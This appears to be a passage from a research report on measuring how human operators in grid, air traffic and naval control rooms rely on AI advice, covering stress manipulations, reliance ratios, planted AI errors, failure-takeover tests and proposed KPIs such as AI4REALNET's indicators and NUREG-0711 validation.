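The researchers then built a decision-support display. It plotted each contact's height and distance over time, showed which planned responses were due, and listed the evidence for and against the system's threat assessment. The software was far simpler than current AI, but the division of labour was similar because the designers deliberately left the decisions to the officers.

Eight expert teams tested an early version of the display. Each team went through two scenarios with it and two without it, in varying order. All four scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many contacts in a short time, and a good number of the contacts were ambiguous. At set moments, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Experts also judged whether the teams took the actions that the rules of engagement required.

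With the display, teams identified more critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios, but not towards the end, when the threats may have become obvious anyway. They were more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they exchanged less sensor data by voice. The display made no difference to how often teams warned an aircraft or illuminated it with radar. Several of the experts argued that the frequency of these actions was a poor measure, since a commander who understands the situation may be right to hold back.

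The trial is good evidence that the display helped professionals in demanding conditions. Because no scenario was calm, the trial can't show whether the display protected them from stress or would have helped just as much in calm conditions. The results also don't separate out cases in which the system's threat assessment was wrong, which is an important gap for a programme that began after a mistaken identification.

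In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe their plan for the last TADMUS experiment, which was to compare eight six-person teams that had the display and special training with eight that had neither. They had found it very hard to get raters to agree on performance scores, so they rewrote the scoring form and retrained the raters. They also intended to use the NASA-TLX to detect differences in perceived stress, although the questionnaire measures load rather than stress.

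### Making a simulated storm stressful

Researchers can choose among several stressors, and most of them change more than the operator's stress.

| Stressor | In the storm scenario | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | The line disconnects at minute 16, not minute 20 | The operator must choose to shift production by minute 4, not minute 8 |
| Alarm flood | 150 alarms, not 38 | There is more to read and sort |
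| Conflicting information | Two meters on the parallel line disagree | The diagnosis is harder, and the best action may differ |
| Noise | Loud alarm tones and voices in the background | Operators may mishear a call |
| Social evaluation | A panel watches and grades the operator | Operators may be more reluctant to overrule the AI |

The first three are closest to a real emergency, which often combines them. In an example from Johnston and colleagues, the rules required crews in the Persian Gulf to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own territorial airspace before warning it, but by then it could already be close enough to fire. Such a scenario is realistic, but if performance drops, the researcher can't tell whether stress or a harder problem caused it.

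Having people judged as they work can add stress without changing what is on their screens or which action is correct. Doroc and colleagues used the best-known form of this method, the Trier Social Stress Test. Participants had five minutes to prepare a job application speech and five minutes to deliver it, then spent five minutes counting down from 2,047 in steps of 17, all while two supposed experts watched. In the low-stress version, they talked about their hobbies and counted up in steps of 15, with nobody watching. A control room trial could run the same storm scenario with and without a grading panel, but fear of embarrassment may affect decisions differently from fear of a blackout.

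To separate stress from difficulty, researchers can vary both. Suppose operators handle storms with few or many alarms, each with and without a panel, and these shares of their decisions are acceptable:

| | Few alarms | Many alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No panel | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Panel | 0.87 | 0.70 |

A trial that compared only the easiest condition with the hardest would show a loss of 0.20 "under stress", but the extra alarms alone account for half of that. The panel alone accounts for 0.03, and the remaining 0.07 appears only when both are present. Doroc and colleagues also varied difficulty and stress separately. Hard puzzles cut accuracy from about 90% to 69%, far more than stress did, and among the people whose cortisol rose, stress did about the same harm on easy and hard puzzles.

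### Checking that operators were stressed

Because stress depends on whether people feel able to cope, an alarm flood that overwhelms a novice may not trouble a veteran. Hou and colleagues add that feeling able to cope can sharpen attention, while feeling threatened tends to impair memory and organisation. Researchers therefore have to check how operators responded as well as describe the stressor.

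The simplest check is to ask people to rate their stress. Doroc and colleagues did this after every ninth puzzle, on a scale from "relaxed" to "stressed". But operators can usually guess which condition is supposed to be stressful and may answer accordingly.

Heart rate responds within seconds, but it also rises with effort. Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions*, had 20 people do a demanding addition task as the stressor while 20 others rested. The addition group had higher heart rates and higher ratings, which the researchers took as a sign of stress, but hard mental work alone could have raised their heart rates. Maggi and Di Nocera mention a similar case, in which 22 nuclear operators managed a simulated large-scale accident and their heart measures agreed with their NASA-TLX ratings. This agreement supports using heart measures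 to assess load, but it doesn't show that the operators felt threatened.

Shields and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition for their meta-analysis. Each study had to use a stressor that earlier research had validated, use one with ingredients known to cause stress, such as being judged on one's performance, or include a biological measure that doesn't also respond to arousal without stress. Cortisol, the usual choice, rises within minutes and stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after the stressor ends, so a saliva sample at minute 14 of the storm might come too early, and one after the run would be more useful.

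Cortisol is awkward to measure in shift workers because its natural level changes over the day. Doroc and colleagues tested people only in the afternoon and told them not to eat for an hour beforehand. They also excluded anyone who worked nights, which few control rooms could do.

The measures of stress also agree poorly with each other. In the same experiment, the cortisol response correlated only weakly with rated stress (0.11) and had no statistically significant correlation with negative mood, pupil size or skin conductance. Skin conductance didn't differ reliably between the stressful task and the harmless one. Timing may be part of the reason, since pupils were wider only for the first dozen puzzles, while cortisol stayed high for about an hour.

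Cortisol also can't be used to gauge how much harm to expect. Shields and colleagues found no significant link between the size of the cortisol response and the loss in working memory. Researchers can use cortisol along with ratings to confirm that a group was stressed, but they shouldn't drop operators who show no response, because a company wants to know how its whole staff will decide in a storm, including the people who stay calm. In the puzzle experiment, 14 of the 41 people analyzed didn't meet the threshold for a response.

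### The loss under stress

Once a trial has a calm and a stressed condition, a simple indicator can express how well decisions hold up:

loss under stress = decision quality when calm − decision quality when stressed

Decision quality here can be the share of acceptable decisions or another of the scores already described. Suppose a trial produces these shares:

| | Calm | Stressed | Loss under stress |
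|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| With AI | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Stress lowers decision quality by 0.20 without AI support and by 0.12 with it, so AI support reduces the loss by 0.08. This is also the difference between the 0.15 that AI support adds to decision quality under stress and the 0.07 it adds without stress.

The loss should always be reported with the scores used to calculate it. If an AI confused operators so much that they scored 0.66 when calm and 0.64 when stressed, the loss would be only 0.02, the smallest of all, even though they would do worse with the AI than without it in both conditions.

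Small trials also can't measure the reduction precisely. If each of the four shares comes from 100 independent decisions, the reduction of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the AI might make no difference to the loss. A reduction of this size would need about 350 decisions per condition to just reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. Using separate groups of calm and stressed operators would make the estimate even less precise. Shields and colleagues calculate that a study would need 688 people in two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they found on selective attention.

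As with load ratings, the comparison is sounder if each operator works in every condition, in varying order. The calm and stressed runs should be at least a day apart, because stress hormones can affect the brain for hours. Practice also affects decisions. In the puzzle experiment, the odds of a correct answer were about 20% higher in the second session.

### Stressed operators and wrong advice

The reduction of 0.08 could still hide a serious weakness. Suppose the trial used 100 cases in each condition, and the AI was wrong in 20 of them:

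| With AI | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 76 acceptable decisions | 76 acceptable decisions |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 16 acceptable decisions | 4 acceptable decisions |
| Total | 92 | 80 |

All of the loss comes from cases where the AI was wrong. Operators corrected 80% of its errors when calm but only 20% under stress. If stressed operators without AI chose well in 65% of the same 20 cases, they would get 13 right, compared with 4 for stressed operators with AI. A trial that included only correct advice would have shown no loss under stress.

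Such a pattern is plausible because checking advice takes working memory and rejecting it after a first look takes flexibility, and stress impaired both abilities in the meta-analysis. Hou and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to look at the problem first. But they also report that stress can lead people to reject correct solutions, so a trial needs enough cases under stress with correct advice, and enough with wrong advice, to show which error its operators make.

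The AI may also be most likely to be wrong in emergencies, since an unusual storm can differ from anything in its training data. A company that seldom sees the AI fail on normal shifts therefore can't assume that wrong advice will be as rare when its operators are under stress. It should report the loss under stress separately for correct and incorrect advice, because an average over both depends on how many AI errors the researchers put into the trial.

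## How can one tell whether operators rely on the AI when they should?

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The way to test for it is to compare operators' decisions after correct and incorrect advice. How often operators accept the advice and how much they say they trust it are easier to measure, but neither shows whether they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

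### What acceptance and trust leave out

Operators who accept an AI's recommendations equally often can make excellent or terrible decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two-thirds of cases and people who follow it in two-thirds of cases. All their decisions are correct if they reject only the AI's errors, but only a third are correct if they reject only correct recommendations. The range of possible results is widest when the acceptance rate equals the AI's accuracy, a match that a manager might find reassuring.

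Operators' trust in an AI is an attitude and can differ from their reliance on it, which is a behavior. An operator who distrusts the AI may still follow it because there is no time to check, and one who trusts it may reject a recommendation that looks odd. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they agreed with its advice. The ratings therefore accounted for about 18% of the variance in agreement, and agreement doesn't show whether the advice was right.

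An operator who agrees with the AI may have followed it or may have reached the same answer independently. To tell which happened, researchers need to know what the operator would have done without the AI.

### Two ratios from 100 decisions

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this by asking for two answers. The person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. Over-reliance means giving up a correct first answer for wrong advice. Under-reliance means keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice. The researchers leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from these whom the person relied on. The other cases give two ratios:

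relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose grid operators work through 100 simulated overloads in this way, each with two possible actions:

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | What the operators did | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
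| Right | Right | 50 | Kept their answer | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switched in 24 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Kept their answer in 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Kept their answer | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 78 |

Relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.80, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. The operators are good at accepting correct advice but poor at rejecting bad advice. Their acceptance rate doesn't show this difference. They ended up agreeing with the AI in 90 of the 100 cases, including 60 where they had agreed with it from the start.

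Some researchers define over-reliance more broadly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used an older definition, which counts every final answer that matches wrong advice. By that definition, the operators over-relied in 16 of the AI's 20 errors, or 80%. The narrower definition excludes the ten cases that the operators would have got wrong anyway, which leaves 6 of 10, or 60%. The older figure is still useful to a company that wants to know how many AI errors reach the grid, but it overstates how often the AI misled someone.

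Both ratios are needed because a design change can improve one and harm the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case. But they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. People became more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

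Schemmer and colleagues found a more favourable pattern when they asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw which words had influenced it. With the highlighted words, relative AI reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.39, while relative self-reliance barely changed (0.72 and 0.69). Average trust was almost the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change.

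The ratios are based on fewer cases than the size of a trial suggests. If the 100 decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.63 to 0.90 for the ratio of 0.80 and about 0.17 to 0.69 for the ratio of 0.40. A company should report the number of cases behind each ratio along with the ratio.

### Whether the AI helped depends on the comparison

The operators got 60 of the 100 cases right at first and 78 after seeing the advice, but the AI alone would have got 80 right. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so these operators don't meet the standard. They would meet it if they resisted seven of the ten misleading recommendations instead of four, or accepted 27 of the 30 helpful ones instead of 24.

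*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) sorts measures of people working with AI into four groups: outcomes, reliance behaviour, safety signals and learning over time. One outcome measure compares the final decisions with those of an ideal chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it. Here the ideal chooser would get 90 cases right, so the operators made 12 avoidable errors, six by rejecting correct advice and six by accepting wrong advice.

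Operators may be unable to meet that standard, because it assumes they know who is right whenever they and the AI disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses as its benchmark the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation. In the example, the two disagree in 40 cases, and the AI is right in 30 of them. Someone who knew only the two answers could do no better than follow the AI every time, which would score 80. To get closer to 90, operators need some sign of which recommendations are bad, such as a meter reading that the AI did not use. If the AI's errors are random and leave no such sign, the ratios will make even an excellent operator look over-reliant.

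Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. Suppose that following wrong advice costs the company 100 units, while rejecting correct advice costs only 10 because the operator falls back on a safe but expensive action. The AI alone would make 20 errors costing 2,000 units. The operators make 22 errors, 16 by following wrong advice and 6 by rejecting correct advice. These cost 1,660 units, so the operators save the company money even though they are less accurate than the AI.

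Pooled experiments show the same split between the two comparisons. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, found that human-AI combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone but 0.23 worse than the better of human or AI. The loss against the better of the two was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as operators often do, and 0.54 where the AI was the stronger partner. Where the human was stronger, the combination outperformed the better of the two by 0.46.

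An experiment cited in that analysis suggests why. It gave people the same kind of AI support, with an accuracy of 73%, for different tasks. The AI's help raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews from 55% to 69%, still below that of the AI alone. It raised their accuracy at classifying birds, which they already did better than the AI, from 81% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who know a task well are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If they are right, operators whose skills fade through disuse lose the ability both to work without the AI and to check it.

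Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This pattern is nearly the same as in the earlier experiments, even though the AI had changed a great deal. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies differed in other ways too, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

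The right comparison depends on the choice the company faces. If law or safety rules require an operator to make the decision, the company should compare the operator using the AI with the same operator working without it. If the company is considering letting the AI act alone, it also needs to know how well the AI would perform without the operator. Fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes in the newer analysis allow a comparison with the AI alone.

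### Asking for an answer before the advice

Each way of testing reliance changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice makes them think about the problem first, which tends to reduce over-reliance. If a company tests operators this way but shows them the advice immediately in daily work, they may resist bad advice less often than the test suggested. Experts may also pay less attention to advice once they have worked out their own answer. Yet 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this design, and 20 used novices as participants.

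Giving a first answer also takes time, and the storm operator could lose the option of shifting production in the meantime. Stopping the simulation clock would prevent this but also remove the time pressure.

Showing the advice from the start is more natural, but then researchers don't know what operators would have decided without it. They can still compare how often operators accept correct and incorrect advice. Lee calls the difference the reliance slope. In the example, operators accept 74 of 80 correct recommendations (92.5%) and 16 of 20 incorrect ones (80%), so the slope is 12.5 percentage points. An operator who was equally likely to accept correct and incorrect advice would have a slope of zero. The slope can't distinguish operators misled by the AI from those who would have been wrong anyway, but comparable runs without the AI would show roughly how many of each to expect.

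### Planting errors

An accurate AI makes too few mistakes for a short test to measure relative self-reliance. If an AI is right 95% of the time, and operators alone would solve 60% of the cases it gets wrong, only 3 in 100 decisions count towards this measure, so collecting 50 would take nearly 1,700 decisions. Researchers therefore select or create cases in which the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but chose the reviews so that participants saw it fail half the time.

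Operators who see the AI make many errors in a test become suspicious, and may then catch more errors and reject more good advice than they would at work. Operators used to a reliable AI are likely to be less alert, as Endsley's automation conundrum suggests, so a test with frequent errors could make them look safer than they are. Withholding feedback, as Schemmer and colleagues did during the main task, makes operators slower to learn how often the AI errs, but they can still recognise some errors themselves.

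One remedy is to plant a few errors among many correct recommendations and analyse each operator's response to the first error separately, since seeing it can change what they expect from later recommendations. The planted errors should also resemble those the AI makes in practice. If it tends to fail when a meter sends old data, a test in which it recommends switching a line that doesn't exist will show only that operators notice obvious errors. Planted errors belong in a simulator, since an operator might act on them.

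### Making the AI fail suddenly

A third kind of test takes the AI away during a task and measures how long the operator needs to take over. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) lists intervention response time and settling time among its timing measures. Suppose the storm assistant freezes at minute 3 with an outdated recommendation still on the screen. The operator notices at minute 6 and orders the right switching at minute 10, and the load falls below the limit at minute 16. The operator took seven minutes to take over, including three to detect the failure, and the system took another six to settle.

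These times should be compared with those of operators who never had the AI. If those operators order the switching at minute 7 on average, the failure delayed the order by three minutes and removed the option of shifting production. Detection should be timed separately because a warning light could shorten it. Slow action after detection suggests that the operator had lost track of the grid or was out of practice.

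Only the first failure surprises an operator. After that, operators will watch the assistant for signs of trouble, so each person provides roughly one measurement of natural behavior, and a trial with 12 operators provides about 12. Even the first response may not be natural if the invitation said that the study was about AI reliability. An obvious outage tests only whether operators can do the work themselves, because a blank panel shows them that the AI has failed. Plausible but wrong advice also tests whether they doubt the AI in the first place.

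### Control work has no single answer

Most of these tests treat a decision as a single choice that is scored once. But an operator controlling a grid makes a series of adjustments, and each one changes the situation for the next. The operator may follow half of a recommendation, wait for a reading, and follow the rest five minutes later. A log could record this as a rejection followed by an unrelated action.

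For actions with a size, researchers can measure partial reliance with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

An operator who first plans to divert 90 megawatts, sees a recommendation of 120 and settles on 105 has moved halfway to the recommendation, which gives a weight of 0.5. The formula doesn't work if the first answer equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. The weight also doesn't show whether the operator was right to move towards the advice, so researchers should calculate it separately for good and bad advice.

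Some AI systems support operators without recommending a decision. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes one for airline pilots who have to divert to another airport. It kept a table of nearby airports up to date and highlighted possible problems with each. Pilots over-relied on it less often than on a system that recommended an airport, and they took about as long to decide. To test reliance on such hints in a control room, researchers could leave out one important warning and check whether operators find the problem themselves. They would then score the whole episode, from the missing warning to the final state of the grid.

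### How load and time pressure change reliance

Checking advice takes mental capacity, so busy operators might check less. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) tested this with EEG in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*. They analysed data from 34 people who identified objects in 240 blurred images. For each image, people had six seconds to choose among four answers, then saw the AI's answer and had six more seconds to keep or change their own. The AI was right 80% of the time. In one of two sessions, a heatmap also showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI's answer.

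The researchers divided the strength of theta waves at the front of the head by that of alpha waves further back, and had software sort each person's first answers into high and low load. The software's sorting matched the researchers' own grouping of the images as easy or hard 79% of the time.

Under high load, people's odds of resisting wrong advice were about a tenth of those under low load (odds ratio 0.101, 95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.210). At that ratio, someone who resisted 80% of wrong advice under low load would resist about 29% under high load. The odds of switching to correct advice did not change significantly (odds ratio 0.787, interval 0.547 to 1.103). People and AI together did better than either alone under low load, but worse than the AI alone under high load. The heatmaps made no significant difference.

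The size of the drop needs caution, partly because of how the researchers adapted the ratio. With four possible answers, a person and the AI can give different wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues count it as over-reliance if the person then switches to the AI's wrong answer, but they leave out cases where the person keeps the original wrong answer. Suppose the AI gets ten easy images wrong. A person who is right about all ten at first and keeps eight of those answers scores 0.80. On ten hard images that the AI also gets wrong, the same person might be right about five at first, keep four of those answers, and swap three wrong answers for the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues' ratio would still be 4/5, or 0.80, but the adapted ratio would be 4/8, or 0.50. People give more wrong first answers on hard images, so the adapted formula probably produces part of the drop.

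The load came from the difficulty of the images, and a correct first answer to a hard image may be a lucky guess that the person has little reason to defend. In a storm, load can come from phone calls and alarms that have nothing to do with the decision. A control room trial could test whether the source of the load matters by giving operators the same overloads and planted errors, with few unrelated alarms in some runs and many in others.

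Time pressure has had a similar effect in other experiments. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked 316 people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice before answering were faster and over-relied on it more than those in the other conditions. People without time pressure showed no such difference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = 0.017), but this result doesn't show whether the extra reliance was a mistake.

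Testing everyone in every condition, as is usually advised, may understate the effect of time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, with 159 people, those who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the researchers removed it. Operators who do the hurried runs first may therefore carry their habits into the calm ones. Using separate groups avoids this but requires more people. In the experiments, over-reliance in the first half of a session also predicted over-reliance in the second, so an average across a whole staff can hide a few operators who accept nearly everything.

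Reliance can also change over weeks. Zhang and Reicherts report that over-reliance grew as people used an AI repeatedly, even when sessions were short and spread out, so fatigue probably doesn't fully explain the increase. A single test before the AI goes into service would miss that growth, but the company might detect it by repeating the test during regular simulator training, with new planted errors each time.

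## Which KPIs have been proposed for AI-assisted control?

A company can't use load ratings, decision scores and reliance ratios to decide whether to adopt an AI assistant until someone sets which measures count and what scores are acceptable. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) noted that no standard protocol existed for testing AI assistants for grid operators, and called for repeatable tests on tasks of increasing difficulty. Confidentiality often stops grid companies from sharing real decision problems, so the paper proposed building realistic synthetic ones.

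*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a literature review, found that researchers in these industries usually measure human-AI interaction by asking users about their perceptions, trust and attitudes. Newer proposals add simulator logs and body sensors, but rarely define an acceptable result.

### AI4REALNET's 62 indicators

AI4REALNET, the European project behind the heart-based Human Assessment Module, has drawn up KPIs for power grids, railways and air traffic. Its evaluation protocol contains 62 KPIs and 12 scenarios, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary on CORDIS, the EU's research results website. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, also on CORDIS, lists three purposes for the protocol: assessing the AI's technical performance and scalability, assessing its robustness and safety, and finding the best balance between AI and human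 in each use case.

Many of the proposed KPIs concern the AI alone. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposes a way to test AI agents that relieve overloaded lines in a simulated power grid. Additional software corrupts the data the AI receives, imitating natural disturbances or an attack. Suppose an AI keeps all lines within their limits 95% of the time with clean data and 80% with corrupted data. The loss of 15 percentage points is a simple measure of robustness, and the time the AI takes to return to 95% is a simple measure of resilience.

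Researchers could use the same technique to plant realistic errors when testing operators. A corrupted meter reading would mislead the AI while the operator's other displays still showed the true state of the grid, and they could check whether the operator noticed the conflict.

On the human side, CORDIS mentions trust, usability and collaboration, with protocols for assessing workload, trust and user experience through InteractiveAI, the project's operator interface. Other measures concern how people and AI learn from each other, how much autonomy operators keep, and long-term effects. The summary doesn't define the individual KPIs or give targets, but the project's software and related studies show where such numbers can come from:

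| Quantity | Possible source | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | NASA-TLX questionnaire | Whether the operator still checks the advice |
| Trust and acceptance | Questionnaire | Whether the operator rejects wrong advice |
| Usability | Questionnaire | Whether decisions improve |
| Stress and cognitive performance | Heart signal | Whether the estimate holds on later shifts |
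| Use of AI suggestions | Event history in the interface | Whether the suggestions were right |
| Robustness and resilience | Simulator runs with corrupted data | Whether operators notice the AI's errors |

Leyli-abadi and colleagues found that railways, air traffic and electricity share some of these evaluation criteria, such as trust in the AI and the relevance of its assistance, while the effects of decisions are mostly specific to each industry. Relevance needs a careful definition, because counting the suggestions operators adopt would reward them for accepting everything.

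Testing this many KPIs also makes false positives likely. If a company tests all 62 at the usual 5% significance level and the AI has no effect on any of them, about three will still appear to change. Before the trial, the company should therefore name the few KPIs it will use to judge the AI, and use the rest to explain the result.

In May 2026, AI4REALNET's publication list on CORDIS did not yet include results from the full protocol in *Evaluation and test protocols*, which plans two validation campaigns. The list consisted mainly of papers on algorithms and design, but it also included a test of GridOptions with working operators. Bessa (2026) reported in *AINETUS* in February that the partners were still testing the code and planned to integrate the components in April on a computer system at RTE, the French grid operator. The project runs until March 2027.

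### Eight operators and a workload of zero

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes that test, which included all eight senior operators who use GridOptions at the grid company TenneT. Each operator attempted 11 small tasks in the control room, and the researchers recorded whether the operator succeeded alone, succeeded with help or failed. Three of the eight later carried out broader tasks without step-by-step guidance and filled in questionnaires on workload and usability.

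| Measure | Source | Operators | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Observation of 11 small tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust | Questionnaire | 8 | 69.2 |
| Workload | NASA-TLX | 3 | 0 |
| Usability | System Usability Scale, with ten statements | 3 | 91.7 |
| Match with the designers' expected steps | Recordings | 3 | 100 |
| Consistency between operators | Recordings | 3 | 99.3 |

The workload score of zero is doubtful because people in other studies gave scores of 12 and 14.8 for just waiting. The researchers had also chosen two of the three operators because they had done so well on the small tasks. The researchers intend the results to serve as a baseline for later releases, but zero is a poor baseline because no improvement could lower it. The score also can't show that GridOptions reduced workload, because there was no comparison with the same work done without the tool.

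Task success shows that operators could navigate the tool, not that they made good decisions. None failed a task, but they could have completed every task and still chosen a poor remedy for an overload. As Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the test included no cases where the AI offered a worse solution, so it provides little evidence of whether operators would notice one.

The spread of the task scores also needs checking before anyone uses them as a baseline. The paper gives an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 6.1 points, but four of the eight operators made no mistakes. If those four each scored 100, the other four must have averaged 80, and the standard deviation would be at least 10. The published figure may be a standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the average and is smaller than the standard deviation.

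For the consistency score, the researchers mapped 20 steps from opening the tool to reading off the switching actions. The only deviation was that operators sometimes skipped the last two steps because they already knew which switches to use. A company that made consistency a target would discourage this harmless shortcut by experts. Its operators could also get a perfect score while all skipping the same safety check.

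### How nuclear validation sets pass marks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review guidance for control rooms, NUREG-0711, calls for integrated system validation late in the design process, when the displays, procedures and crew can be tested together. Trained crews work through normal operations, accidents and equipment failures in a realistic simulator. The measures cover the state of the plant, the crew's tasks, situation awareness and workload.

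NUREG-0711 distinguishes measures used to decide whether a design passes from diagnostic measures, which help explain the result. In the storm, losing the parallel line could mean that the design fails, while a high NASA-TLX score would prompt the designers to look for a cause. Labeling each KPI as one type or the other would make a list of 62 much easier to use.

The guidance leaves it to the company to set the pass marks and justify them. They can come from four sources, each with a counterpart in the storm:

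| Basis for the pass mark | Storm example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering requirement | The line disconnects after 20 minutes | Few mental states have such a limit |
| Benchmark | The same operators' results without AI | The old way of working may not be safe enough |
| Norm from many other systems | The average NASA-TLX score of 42 across 556 papers | Other tasks may not be comparable |
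| Expert judgement | A panel decides which switching operations are acceptable | Experts may disagree |

An engineering requirement is usually the strongest basis, because it follows from what the equipment can withstand. For workload, which has no established redline, a benchmark is more useful than a norm.

An AI assistant can go through the same kind of validation if the company adds wrong advice and sudden loss of the assistant to the list of equipment failures.

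### Measures for air traffic, railways and a particle detector

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with one as a team. Viebahn and colleagues place GridOptions in the assistance mode because the operator makes every decision and carries out every action. If a later release used the teaming mode, GridOptions' earlier scores would not be a sufficient baseline. The company would also have to measure how well the operator and the AI hand work to each other, and whether each detects what the other has missed.

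The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's air traffic research partnership, gives a target of 80% for the share of controllers' requests that an assistant should recognise. The developers are also refining the monitoring of controllers' workload and attention. Whether 80% is enough depends on how much time each failure takes to correct, compared with the time each recognised request saves. Suppose a recognised request saves a controller 5 seconds and a failure takes 15 seconds to correct. The assistant would then break even at 75%, and at 80% it would save an average of only one second per request. The project could meet its recognition target and still leave controllers as busy as before, so it needs a workload target as well.

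The partnership hopes to increase capacity and reduce workload at peak times, but these goals can conflict. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that the number of aircraft a sector can accept depends largely on how much work its controllers can sustain. Suppose a controller's load is 0.8 and an assistant cuts the work per aircraft by 20%, lowering the load to 0.64. If managers respond by accepting 25% more aircraft, the load returns to 0.8 and the workload KPI shows no change. But if the assistant then fails, the load rises to 1.0, which leaves no spare capacity. A workload KPI should therefore include the traffic level, and the company should also test that level with the assistant switched off.

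Some systems use a workload estimate to decide when the AI intervenes. *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2026) describes CODA, a European air traffic project whose software proposes handing certain tasks or flights to the AI. The software takes into account current and predicted traffic, upcoming tasks, and the controller's workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance.

If CODA takes over flights when a controller's estimated load peaks, a later fall in that estimate isn't enough to show that the handover worked. Peaks often pass on their own, and part of each one may be measurement error that is unlikely to recur a minute later. Researchers would need a separate measure, such as decision quality, and a comparison in which the system detects similar peaks but does nothing. They should also test controllers just after the AI returns the flights, when the controllers may have lost track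 of them.

Choosing a measure is difficult for companies without human factors specialists. SafeTeam, a European aviation project, proposes metrics for each aspect of human performance that a digital assistant might affect, and states the expertise and time each one requires. Companies can use this information to choose a simple test they can repeat every year, which may be more useful than a sophisticated one they run once.

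SafeTeam's *Human-machine collaboration in en-route operations* covers managing workload and traffic complexity, and includes an initial assessment of a complexity metric. Complexity is part of task load. A complexity metric can help a control centre predict which sectors will become difficult, but if an assistant changes only how controllers handle the traffic, the score will stay the same however much the assistant helps. To measure the benefit, evaluators need to compare controllers' load or decisions at the same level of complexity.

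A developer can also use a standard from regulation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses a regulated assessment framework to test AI agents. Passing would be evidence that an agent can handle the traffic in the test, but it wouldn't show how well a controller supervises the agent or how quickly the controller could take over.

KPIs can also miss work that automation moves from one person to another. In the railway trials described in Europe's Rail's *BP report from mainline capacity assessment including testing OC* (2026), operators generally recognised benefits of automatic train operation, such as greater consistency and predictability, but the trials also revealed problems with trust, procedures, interface design and the distribution of workload. If a dispatcher's NASA-TLX score falls by 10 points while a colleague's rises by 15, a KPI that covers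 only the dispatcher will show an improvement. The average across both would rise slightly but still hide a colleague close to overload, so the company should report each role separately.

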